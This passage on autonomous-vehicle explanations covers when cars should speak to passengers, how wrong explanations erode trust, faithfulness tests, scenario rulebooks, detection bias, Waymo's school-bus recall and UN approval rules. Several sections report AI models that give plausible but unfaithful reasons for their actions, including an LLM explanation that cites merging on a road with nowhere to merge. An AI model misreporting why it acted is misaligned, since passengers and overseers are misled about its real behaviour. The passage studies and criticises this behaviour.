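Passengers soon tire of a car that announces every event. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) gave 41 people virtual-reality rides in the passenger seat of an AV. One version announced every event aloud immediately. The other spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on the event and on what the passenger was doing. The table shows average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, listing the version that announced everything first.

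| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective version | Appropriate | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66 → 4.46 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Work zone | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37 → 4.61 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Immediate | 6.05 → 6.07 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | 20 seconds later | 4.17 → 5.20 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
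| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | 20 seconds later | 4.05 → 5.00 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Mild slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68 → 5.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |

Across all six events, the selective version lowered the interruption rating from 3.71 to 2.14. Usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71, entirely because of the silent cases, and trust did not change. Delaying a message therefore seems better than dropping it, as long as the information is still useful later.

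For the emergency vehicle, both versions gave the same message at the same moment, yet participants rated the interruption at 1.90 in one and 2.46 in the other. A gap of about half a point can evidently arise even when the message and its timing are the same. The overall drop in interruption is much larger than that, but the overall rise in appropriateness, from 4.50 to 5.09, is about the same size.

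Passengers also disagreed about when the car should stay silent. Those who already trusted AVs tended to prefer the selective version, with a correlation of 0.79 between prior trust and the gain in appropriateness. One participant wanted to hear about the emergency vehicle because the message "confirms that the car noticed the event too." A company could therefore make selective messages the default and let nervous passengers ask for more. The participants were all aged 19 to 30, so older passengers may need a different default.

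Delaying the explanation by 20 seconds would be useless behind the cyclist because the message would arrive just as the wait ended. A passenger who is watching the road can see the cyclist and needs at most a line on the screen. Someone absorbed in a video may not notice a short wait at all. The car should speak immediately if the passenger has just asked it to hurry, or if the wait will noticeably change the arrival time.

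### What to say, and how

A message can give the action ("waiting"), the reason ("cyclist ahead, solid line") or the value behind the decision ("the car does not cross a solid line to save a few seconds"). The 41 participants described in *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving on Driving Performance, Cognitive Load* (2024) wanted to know what the car perceives, how it will behave and why. In the survey reported in *What's Happening* (2025), 21 of 30 people felt uneasy when they could not understand an AV's behaviour, and 27 expected to trust it more if it explained itself. That expectation is weak evidence, because people often misjudge how they will react.

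Passengers can usually feel what the car is doing, such as slowing down, so a short explanation should focus on the reason. Stating the value behind the choice matters most when the passenger might have chosen differently, for example after asking the car to overtake. Koo and colleagues used obstacles as reasons, and later experiments have mostly used objects and events too. These experiments do not show how a passenger would react to hearing that somebody else's safety came first.

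Molaei and colleagues found that interactive text answers helped people understand an AV's decisions better than only watching the car did. A short message with a "Why?" button could therefore give curious passengers more detail without disturbing the others.

Speech reaches passengers who are looking at their phones, but it interrupts them. Text on a screen stays available until they want it. Explanations of routine waits should therefore appear on the screen, with speech used for messages that passengers have to act on or have asked for. Deaf and blind passengers need to be able to change these settings. A supervising driver should hear urgent messages, because reading takes their eyes off the road.

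More detailed explanations can also expose more of the vehicle's mistakes. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that the level of detail had no significant effect on how safe or anxious passengers felt, and that small visible errors did not matter while the car drove correctly. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), a study with 39 participants, found that passengers generally felt less safe when detailed explanations revealed many perception errors rather than few.

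A company should not treat this as a reason to keep its messages vague, because vague messages would make passengers feel safer without reducing their risk. They would be worst for a supervising driver, who needs to know when the system is confusing a cyclist with a parked motorcycle. If detailed messages reveal many errors, the company should improve the perception system before it shortens the messages.

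### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States short videos of simulated AV rides. Each person watched nine situations, each in three versions. The driving was the same in all three, but the car's explanation was either correct, wrong about the reason, or wrong about both the action and the reason. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the two wrong explanations were "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" and "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road".

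| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the AV | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the AV's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

The share of cases in which people would rather rely on the AV than take control fell from about 37 percent to 24 percent and then to 16 percent. Confidence fell another 0.45 points if the wrongly stated action would have caused a crash.

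The loss of confidence in the driving may be reasonable, although Kaufman and colleagues call it surprising because the driving had not changed. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified the pedestrian, and next time the mistake could matter. This inference fails only if a separate program wrote the message without access to the information the planner used, and passengers cannot tell whether that happened.

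The effect is probably larger in the experiment than in a real car. Participants saw the same situation three times and could compare the messages, while a passenger hears one message and may be looking elsewhere. The experiment also had no version without a message, so it cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

### Software that decides whether to explain

In June 2026, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, presented a simulated robotaxi in which a language model decides whether an explanation is necessary. It works in four steps:

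1. A language model turns the passenger's words into one of three requests (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop) and asks the passenger to confirm it.
2. A network trained by reinforcement learning drives accordingly. Once a second, it chooses one of seven changes in speed.
3. A second language model receives the request, the action and a summary of the surroundings within 50 metres. Its instructions call for an explanation only if the action clearly conflicts with or delays the request for a clear safety reason.
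4. If so, a third model writes one or two friendly sentences about the most safety-relevant factor nearby.

The car explains why it is slowing for a red light if the passenger has asked it to hurry, and otherwise stays quiet. This is a sensible basic rule because it interrupts the passenger only when the car seems to disobey.

The first model interpreted 32 of 33 test requests correctly. Its one mistake, reading a request to stop as a request for a gentler ride, is the most dangerous kind of error here. The confirmation step can also delay a stop. In the three seconds it might take to answer "You want me to stop, is this correct?", a car at the simulated average speed of 16 km/h travels another 13 metres. For an urgent stop, the car should start braking safely before asking for confirmation.

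The car completed 25 simulated runs in each driving style without a collision. Braoui and colleagues judged the explanations only by reading examples, and no passengers took part. They found that explanations of small speed changes added little. The road had a single lane in each direction and the car could not move sideways, so the runs did not test how the system decides whether to overtake a cyclist.

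The rule for staying silent also doesn't account for risk to people outside the car. The "fast" style was less than 3 percent faster than the "comfort" style on average, but it followed the vehicle ahead at 3 seconds instead of 6.4. The rule doesn't prompt the system to mention this because the car is doing what the passenger asked. A company that uses such a rule should add a second trigger for actions that put noticeably more risk on someone outside.

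The third model's instructions also steer it towards giving safety as the reason for every conflict. If the car refuses to overtake because the law forbids it, the passenger may hear that the manoeuvre would be dangerous. In one printed example, the explanation is that the car is accelerating to "smoothly merge with traffic ahead", although the simulated road had nowhere to merge. A passenger reading a book instead of watching the road would probably believe this explanation.

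### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable, and faithful if it names what caused the vehicle's action. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but they can't tell just by reading it whether it is faithful.

An AV that learns from good human explanations can still give the wrong reason for its own actions. *NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected explanations of 2,050 driving events on Australian roads from 35 experienced drivers and driving instructors. Software can learn from these how an instructor would justify slowing down near a cyclist. But an AV may give that explanation even when it slowed down for another reason, such as a shadow that its camera system misidentified as an object.

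The test for faithfulness is to change the stated cause and see whether the decision changes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to four models that write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. The researchers edited that reasoning, for instance changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the effect of merely paraphrasing the reasoning and compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras.

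Changing the meaning of the text moved the trajectory of Alpamayo-1.5, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, 14 to 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did. The average for two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, was only about 3 percent. Deleting their text or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect, about 16 percent. These two models needed some text in that position, but its meaning had little effect on the trajectory.

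Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models went in the direction they had stated. On one dataset, AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155, slightly less than the half expected by chance. Part of Alpamayo-1.5's low score may be due to the measure, which uses the side where the trajectory ends, so a car that moves slightly right on a left-hand bend still counts as going left. AutoVLA described its driving well, although the driving barely depended on its descriptions.

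A description that has no influence on the driving can still be faithful if it gives the real cause, so the more direct test is to change the scene. Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that a model had identified as important, then ran the model again. In the three models tested this way, the new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new trajectory did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left", but its trajectory stayed almost the same.

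Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, used videos of the moments before accidents. They masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or a piece of background, and recorded how often a model changed its decision to stop, slow down or keep going. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked. One typical model changed its decision in about 46 percent of cases, whichever of the three was masked. Some of this may be general instability, but if masking the background changes a model's decisions as often as masking the cause, there is little support for the reasons the model states.

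Training the models to reason about how an accident could have been avoided mainly made them more cautious, not more selective. On videos without accidents, versions of one model that had this training chose to stop or slow down in 61 to 69 percent of cases, compared with 12 to 25 percent for versions without it. A passenger in a car using such a model might hear a fluent description of a hazard when the car actually slowed because of this general tendency.

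Both studies used openly available research models, so they cannot show how faithful a commercial robotaxi's explanations are. They do show that a company should have to test whether its explanations are faithful before presenting them to passengers as the reason for the vehicle's choices. The rule "pressures" of the learned planner described earlier need the same test.

### Testing a reason in the cyclist case

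Suppose the car waits behind the cyclist and tells the passenger "Waiting because of oncoming traffic". An engineer can replay the scene, changing one thing at a time. The scores below use the earlier formula, which adds total risk, seconds of delay and 20 points for crossing the solid line. The close pass is not allowed.

| Change in the replay (illustrative) | Wait | Pass wide | What the car does |
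|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 30 | Waits |
| No oncoming car | 22 | 24 to 27 | Waits |
| Broken line instead of a solid one | 22 | 10 | Passes wide |
| Expected wait of 30 seconds instead of 20 | 32 | 30 | Passes wide |

The second row has a range because the passenger's own risk would also fall by an unknown amount without an oncoming car. The car waits in any case, so its choice came from the solid line and the short expected wait, not from oncoming traffic. "Waiting because of oncoming traffic" is therefore an unfaithful explanation, though it is plausible and many human drivers would give the same reason.

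This test can miss a cause when either of two causes would be enough to produce the decision. If the solid line were a strict constraint and a truck were also approaching, the car would still wait after the engineer removed either one, so the engineer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Engineers therefore need to remove likely causes together as well as separately. A learned planner's decision may also vary when nothing relevant has changed, so engineers should run each replay many times and compare the results with those from irrelevant changes, such as a different shop sign.

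### A poor message and a better one

A poor message for the cyclist case would be:

> I'm slowing down to keep you safe. Your safety is my top priority!

It does not mention the cyclist, the solid line or the length of the wait. It is also misleading about whose safety is at stake, since ruling out the close pass mainly protects the cyclist. The passenger may conclude that the car always puts its occupants first.

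A better spoken message is:

> Waiting behind a cyclist, probably less than half a minute.

The screen can add "Solid centre line, and not enough room to pass in this lane." If the passenger asks why the car doesn't squeeze past, the screen can display "The car leaves cyclists at least 1.5 metres, even when that takes longer." This answer states the value behind the choice without lecturing the passenger, and an engineer can check each part of it by replaying the scene.

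The car should leave out its estimate of the wait when that estimate is unreliable. Kaufman and colleagues' results suggest that if the car predicts a one-minute wait and the cyclist is still ahead after a minute, the mistake could reduce confidence in the driving too.

### Emergencies

When a crash is unavoidable, a car has no time to ask its user what to do, although some early proposals imagined this. In the earlier test in which two vehicles suddenly blocked both lanes, the AV had about 1.3 seconds before impact, enough for a voice to say three words at a normal speaking rate. The user would still have to understand the situation, weigh one person's risk against another's and answer, while the car lost the distance it needed to brake.

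Even with an extra second or two, a startled person would react by reflex rather than make a considered moral choice. They would have less information than the car's planning software, and might later be blamed for a decision they never really made. The company has to set the priorities in advance, and the car has to brake without waiting for permission.

For a supervising driver, the most useful information comes before an emergency, from a simple display of what the system has detected. If there is a cyclist on the road but not on the display, the driver knows to take over. When the system needs help, it should state the required action and the location of the hazard, such as "Take over. Cyclist ahead." The safest group in Koo and colleagues' study heard an action and a reason together. Such a message may annoy drivers a little, but this is acceptable because they will rarely hear it.

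The warning also has to come early. A car travelling at 36 km/h closes on a cyclist riding at 15 km/h at nearly 6 metres per second. If a distracted driver needs five seconds to look up, understand and steer (an illustrative figure), the warning has to come at least 29 metres before the cyclist, plus the distance the manoeuvre takes. If the system cannot give that much notice, it should slow the car itself.

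A robotaxi passenger can do almost nothing during sudden braking, but a message such as "Braking hard" may help them hold on. The explanation can wait until the car has stopped, and it should come after the interface has asked about injuries and offered a way to reach help.

### What a record should contain after a crash

MIT CSAIL's *The Car Can Explain!* is a research project on cars that share control with a driver. It starts from the expectation that police, insurers and the people harmed will want to know who or what is accountable. The project combines explanations simple enough for ordinary users with rigorous technical support, so the same record has to serve readers with quite different needs.

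| Reader | What they need |
|---|---|
| User | What the car did and why, in plain words; which settings and requests were active; what the user did; which messages the car gave, and when |
| Investigator | Sensor data; every object detected, including changes of classification; the trajectories considered, with their risks, scores and limits; steering and pedal inputs; contact with remote staff; software version |
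| Injured person | What the car detected about them, and when; the options it had and the priority it applied; who operates and insures it; how to obtain the evidence and have somebody independent check it |

The investigator needs this much detail because a record of speed and braking alone would not have shown that the Uber vehicle in Tempe kept reclassifying the pedestrian, or that the driver in the Texas crash had overridden Tesla's system.

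The record should also cover at least the full minute before a crash. Overtaking the cyclist takes about 4.3 seconds, so if the car crashed near the end of the manoeuvre, a five-second record would barely include the decision to stop waiting. Suppose the car crossed the solid line because it estimated a 30-second wait, but the road would have opened up after 10 seconds. The faulty estimate led it to take a risk that its own policy did not justify, and an investigator could discover this only if the car had stored the estimate.

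The injured person is in the weakest position because the company holds the data and may have an interest in what it shows. Keeping a secure copy with an independent body would make the data harder to alter or lose. Some of the data will show bystanders or the inside of the cabin, and those parts should go only to people who need them for the investigation.

If a language model writes the summary, the company should label it as a summary and link every sentence to the stored data. For example, "The car braked as soon as it detected the cyclist" is a claim about two recorded times, and the cyclist's lawyer should be able to check both. Investigators can also test a stated cause by replaying the crash without it.

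### Signals to people outside

Lights or displays on the outside of an AV can show what the car is about to do ("Stopping") or tell people what to do ("Cross now"). Announcing the car's own action is safer, because the AV controls whether it stops but not what other drivers do. A pedestrian who obeys "Cross now" may step in front of a car in the next lane. When several people are waiting, it is also unclear which of them the instruction is for.

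The crossing studies that Kapania and colleagues cite suggest that pedestrians judge when to cross largely by a car's distance and speed, so an AV should slow down early and visibly, and its display should never contradict its motion. A display that reads "Stopping" while the car is still travelling at 40 km/h could be worse than no display. Studies that directly compare motion with displays would be stronger evidence, especially if they included children and people with poor sight.

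The cyclist can't see a display on the front of the car because her back is to it. She can judge the car's intention only by its sound and distance, so the car can signal that intention most clearly by staying well back until it has room to pass.

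## Testing the vehicle and its interface

A company that promises to leave cyclists 1.5 metres of room should be able to show that its cars do so and that passengers have understood the promise. This requires testing both the vehicle and the people who use it, and both kinds of test should start from the values the company has stated.

### From a value to a pass mark

Engineers can turn a stated value into a test in five steps:

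1. Write the value as a claim that could prove false. "We respect cyclists" can't fail a test, but "the car never overtakes a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of space" can.
2. Choose a scenario in which the value conflicts with another aim, such as saving the passenger time. On a wide empty road, almost any car leaves enough room.
3. Choose a measure that somebody outside the company could repeat.
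4. Set the pass mark before running the test, because a team that has seen the results will be tempted to pick a mark that the car meets.
5. Name one person who answers for the result and has the power to delay the release.

The table applies these steps to the cyclist and to related cases. The pass marks are illustrative.

| Stated value | Scenario | Measure | Pass mark | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
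| Cyclists get enough room, even if the trip takes longer | Slow cyclist, solid line, passenger asks the car to hurry | Smallest clearance while overtaking | 1.5 m in every run | Head of planning |
| The car crosses a solid line only where the law allows | Cyclists at 15 and 17 km/h, where the legal limit for the exception is 16 | Crossings outside the exception | None | Head of legal compliance |
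| Nobody bears too much risk | Oncoming cars at different speeds and distances | Risk to each person | 10 per million manoeuvres | Safety director |
| The car detects everybody | Adults, children and wheelchair users, by day and night | Distance at which the car first recognises each person | No group more than 5% below the average | Head of perception |
| Users know what the car will do | New users predict its behaviour in ten situations | Correct predictions, compared with people who haven't seen the interface | 80%, and 20 points above the comparison group | Head of interface design |

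### Violations, risks and weights

Engineers should report violations of each rule separately, in order of priority, because a single total can favour the wrong version of the software. Suppose two versions each meet 10,000 simulated cyclists. Version A makes 3 close passes and brakes hard 620 times, while version B makes 41 close passes and brakes hard 310 times. B has fewer violations in total (351 compared with 623), but A is the better version because it breaks the more important rule, the one on close passes, less often.

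Test reports should give risk separately for passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and list smaller groups, such as children and road workers, on their own lines. Each figure needs a sensible denominator. If a robotaxi service expands into a city with few cyclists, its cyclist collisions per mile will fall even though the cars drive no better. Measuring collisions per cyclist overtaken would avoid this problem.

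Engineers can't test such limits quickly because collisions are so rare. If a car passes cyclists 300,000 times without hitting one, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a collision is below 10 per million passes. (This limit is 3 divided by the number of collision-free passes.) A major software update may make the earlier passes irrelevant, in which case the count must start again. Engineers therefore also need measures they can record on every pass, such as clearance and speed, and simulations that concentrate on dangerous cases.

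The third vehicle test is to change each weight slightly and see whether the car's behaviour changes a lot. The published score in the earlier disclosure example was total risk, plus the delay in seconds, plus 20 for crossing the solid line. A wide pass adds 6 per million to the total risk and itself delays the passenger by 2 seconds, so the car passes wide when the expected delay in seconds is more than

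2 + (6 + line penalty) / weight on delay

With these illustrative figures, changes of 10 percent have the following effects:

| Change in the weights (illustrative) | Expected delay above which the car passes wide |
|---|---|
| None | 28 s |
| Line penalty 10% lower or higher | 26 s or 30 s |
| Weight on delay 10% higher or lower | 26 s or 31 s |
| Both changes that favour passing | 24 s |
| Both changes that favour waiting | 33 s |

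These changes seem tolerable because waiting and passing wide both keep each person's risk within the limit of 10 per million. Without the clearance constraint and the line penalty, increasing the weight on delay from 2.4 to 2.6 would switch the car from a wide pass to a close one and raise the cyclist's risk from 2 to 12 per million. A suitable pass mark is that no 10 percent change adds more than 5 per million to anyone's risk.

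A learned planner may have no such weights to change. Its developers can instead train it several times from different random starting points and compare how the copies treat the cyclist. If one copy waits and another squeezes past, the training does not determine the value.

### ScenicRules and the Reasonable Crowd

Companies need not invent every scenario themselves. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, published a set of tests that scores driving software against 19 rules in seven ranked groups. The default order is:

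1. **Safety-critical:** rules that directly affect people's safety, such as avoiding collisions.
2. **Road compliance:** keeping to the structure of the road.
3. **Safety-enhancing:** rules that make traffic safer and smoother without preventing an immediate danger.
4. **Social interpretability:** driving in a way that others can predict.
5. **Precautionary:** reducing risks that might arise later.

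Progress and passenger comfort have the lowest priority. Users can move whole groups up or down, for example to put progress above road compliance for an ambulance.

This default order needs care in the cyclist case, because squeezing past the cyclist may score higher in the tests than crossing the line to give her room. Staying on the correct side of the road seems to belong to road compliance, which ranks above the safety-enhancing group that seems to include clearance. Waiting would still score highest, because delay counts for so little.

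Chang and colleagues wrote the scenarios in Scenic, a programming language in which a tester can give a range instead of a fixed value for quantities such as another car's speed. They chose 200 common situations to cover many combinations of manoeuvres. They also reconstructed 27 near-accidents from collision reports that AV companies had filed in California. They used a language model to draft the programs for these and corrected them by hand where necessary.

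The next tests used two simple drivers, one that followed a given path by fixed rules and one that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. For each scenario, a search program tried 30 combinations of parameter values to find ones that would make the driver break rules. The score runs from 0, when the driver breaks no rule, to 1, when it breaks all of them, and higher-ranked rules count for more.

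| Scenarios | Rule-based driver: runs with a violation | Average score | Learned driver: runs with a violation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

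The learned driver did worse in common situations and better in near-accidents, so a company that tested only one kind of situation could pick the wrong driver. The percentages are high partly because they include violations of minor rules and because the search was designed to find failures. They don't estimate how often such software would break rules in normal traffic, and neither driver resembles a commercial robotaxi. The score also doesn't measure the size of a violation, so 1.49 m of clearance counts the same as 0.8 m. The program that generated the common scenarios supports only cars and pedestrians, so a company would have to add the cyclist.

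To check whether their ranking matched human judgement, Chang and colleagues used data from *The Reasonable Crowd*, a 2021 study by Bassam Helou and colleagues. The data cover 92 scenarios, each with several possible trajectories, and people judged which of two trajectories was better. For one pair, eight people preferred the first trajectory and two preferred the second.

The default ranking agreed with the crowd's preference in 80.9 percent of comparisons, almost as often as the typical participant, who agreed about 84 percent of the time. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the judgements, agreed in 82.3 percent of comparisons, and the rulebook from the 2021 study agreed in 78.4 percent.

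Agreement rose to 86 percent when Chang and colleagues chose a separate ranking for each scenario. They seem to have tuned and scored these rankings on the same judgements, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. One change is still informative. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the default ranking favoured swerving away, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had approached it.

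A rule's definition mattered as well as its rank. When Chang and colleagues checked whether just the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell by 2 percentage points.

The comparison left out progress and comfort because the data did not support them, so it provides no evidence on whether people would rather wait 20 seconds behind the cyclist or pass her. That is the main trade-off in this case. Disagreement could also be frequent in scenes with cyclists even if agreement averages 81 percent overall, so companies should report agreement for each group of road users.

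### People whom the sensors may miss

All these tests assume that the car has detected the people around it. In 2019 Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern tested standard image-recognition models on pedestrians in a public collection of driving images. On average, the models were about 5 percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. Xinyue Li, Zhenpeng Chen and colleagues later tested eight research detectors, which missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults.

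The evidence on mobility aids is more anecdotal. Jutta Treviranus, an inclusive-design researcher in Toronto, has described testing experimental driving models with a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The models would have driven into her. After their developers added more pictures of wheelchair users to the training data, the models made the same mistake with greater confidence, presumably because most people in those pictures were moving forwards.

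These results come from research models, mostly working from single camera images. Lidar supplies its own light, so skin tone and darkness should affect detection less in a robotaxi that uses it, but a child is still a smaller target than an adult and more easily hidden behind a parked car. Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to publish detection rates by age, skin tone or mobility aid. The older studies are therefore a good reason to demand the test, even though they don't reliably show how current vehicles would perform.

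A car can also hit a child it has detected. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's account that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo added that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

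If Waymo's figures are right, the braking that slowed its car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 mph in the same distance. A slightly lower approach speed might therefore have prevented the impact. US regulators are examining how Waymo intends its cars to drive near schools. A detection test should continue until the car has stopped and record any impact speed.

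### Testing what the interface does to people

Testing an interface requires at least three measures. The first is comprehension, the share of situations in which users correctly predict what the vehicle will do. The second is calibrated trust, which is reliance that matches what the vehicle can do, so a test has to include situations the vehicle can't handle. The third is the effect on behaviour, such as whether a supervising driver takes over in time. Robotaxi passengers can also create danger, so a good test would record whether they check for cyclists before opening the door.

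A satisfaction survey measures none of these. In a hypothetical test, 100 supervising drivers use interface A, which shows when the system has low confidence, and another 100 use interface B, which hides this and reassures them. Each driver faces the same number of situations, ten. The system can handle eight of them, but in the other two it would pass a cyclist too closely.

| Illustrative results | A: shows doubts | B: reassures |
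|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, 0 to 10 | 6.4 | 8.2 |
| Correct answers about the system's behaviour | 780 of 1,000 | 610 of 1,000 |
| Relied on the system when it could cope | 600 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Relied on the system when it could not | 40 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Right decision overall | 760 of 1,000 | 830 of 1,000 |

Drivers like B better because it interrupts them less and never reports a weakness. They don't rate it lower for dangers they didn't notice. The simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues suggests that in practice, too, drivers can prefer a less safe interface.

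The last row is also misleading. B produces more right decisions because most situations are easy, but the number of close passes that drivers fail to prevent rises from 40 to 130. Somebody who relied on the system every time would make the right decision in 80 percent of situations without understanding it.

A better measure of calibration is the difference between the two reliance rates. It is 75 − 20 = 55 percentage points for A, 95 − 65 = 30 for B, and 0 for someone who always relies on the system. Designers need a separate limit on reliance when the system can't handle the situation, because that is the error that injures people.

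### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's conduct around school buses shows what can happen when a test programme misses a conflict between values. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its flashing red signals and wait until the bus moves off, its driver waves them on or the signals stop. The law protects children who may be crossing where an approaching driver cannot see them.

Waymo's cars often slowed or stopped for school buses as required, but some then drove on while the buses' signals were still active. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly and then continued while a student was crossing.

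NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, and Waymo announced a recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the explanation in Waymo's filing. The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car waiting for a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. The rule against holding up buses had therefore overridden the rule that protects children getting off them.

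The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until the corrected release of 5 November, and Waymo had updated the cars by 17 November. Violations continued, and Blad reports that by late January Austin had counted 23 and asked Waymo to stop operating while students are using the buses.

A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms without crashing, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

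In November 2026, NHTSA began a review of 2,895 vehicles to see whether the recall had worked. The agency wrote that "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the date of the remedy, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and schools close for much of the summer. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be a better measure. Waymo has said its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, so the failure rate may be very low. A low rate would also explain why ordinary testing could miss the fault. If a car failed once in 1,000 encounters, for example, a test of 100 random encounters would have about a 90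 percent chance of missing the fault.

A test of rule violations by priority would have been the most likely to find the original fault. Engineers would put the AV in front of a stopped bus with active signals, place another priority vehicle behind the AV, and vary the wait from a few seconds to several minutes. The AV would fail if it moved forward at all before the signals stopped. Because its courtesy rule is active throughout, the test would show whether that rule can override the requirement to stay stopped.

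That test would not have caught the remote assistant's mistake. Engineers would also have to give the car a false "No" while its cameras can see the stop arm, and require it to stay stopped or ask a second person. Waymo should have replayed every recorded violation with the new software before declaring the problem fixed. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents after the update, so these two tests might still leave some unexplained.

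The NTSB also found that six vehicles, including the Waymo car, passed the same bus on 12 January. A company that tested its car against the behaviour of surrounding traffic might have considered the car's conduct normal.

### What approval and monitoring rules require

The first worldwide rules for AVs are nearly in force. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Countries belong to two different treaties on vehicle rules, so the forum adopted the same requirements twice, as UN Regulation No. 185 and as a global technical regulation.

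Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a notification by the United Nations (2026). CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the group that drafted the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027.

A manufacturer will have to provide:

- a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, with regular audits;
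- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk;
- results from simulations, test tracks and real roads, with proof that the simulations are credible;
- monitoring of vehicles in use, with reports to the authorities;
- a recorder for safety-related data.

The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, adds that the vehicle must not cause a collision and must aim to make an unavoidable one less severe. The draft set no numerical limits and did not specify whose injuries matter more if protecting one person endangers another.

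Regulators chose this approach deliberately. The rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass marks, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A proposed text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the comparison with a "competent and careful human driver", and authorities would not presume that any one method is better. Two companies could therefore gain approval for vehicles that treat the cyclist quite differently.

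Sidley explains that the rules would not automatically change US law. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal regulation specifically covers automated driving systems. NHTSA relies largely on incident reports, investigations and recalls, so it often learns about a fault only after it appears on the road. In 2026, NHTSA asked to continue its incident reporting for another three years while requiring less of companies. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China has published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

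A few rules contain ethical conditions beyond general safety. As adopted in 2022, the EU's technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles forbid software to weigh lives by personal characteristics or to give lower priority to protecting people outside the vehicle than to protecting its occupants (European Commission, 2022). German law and Britain's draft principles, described earlier, also contain such conditions.

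A manufacturer can meet the ban on personal characteristics by keeping age and sex out of the planner. The EU's second condition goes further and would rule out an egoistic setting. But it concerns the protection of lives, so a company could comply and still choose almost any weight on delay when the car is behind a cyclist.

None of these rules clearly requires a company to prove that it divides everyday risk fairly. Regulators could ask for this proof within the safety case, without waiting for a new treaty. They could require a separate claim for each group of road users, the results of changing each weight by 10 percent, and the longest time the car will wait behind a cyclist.
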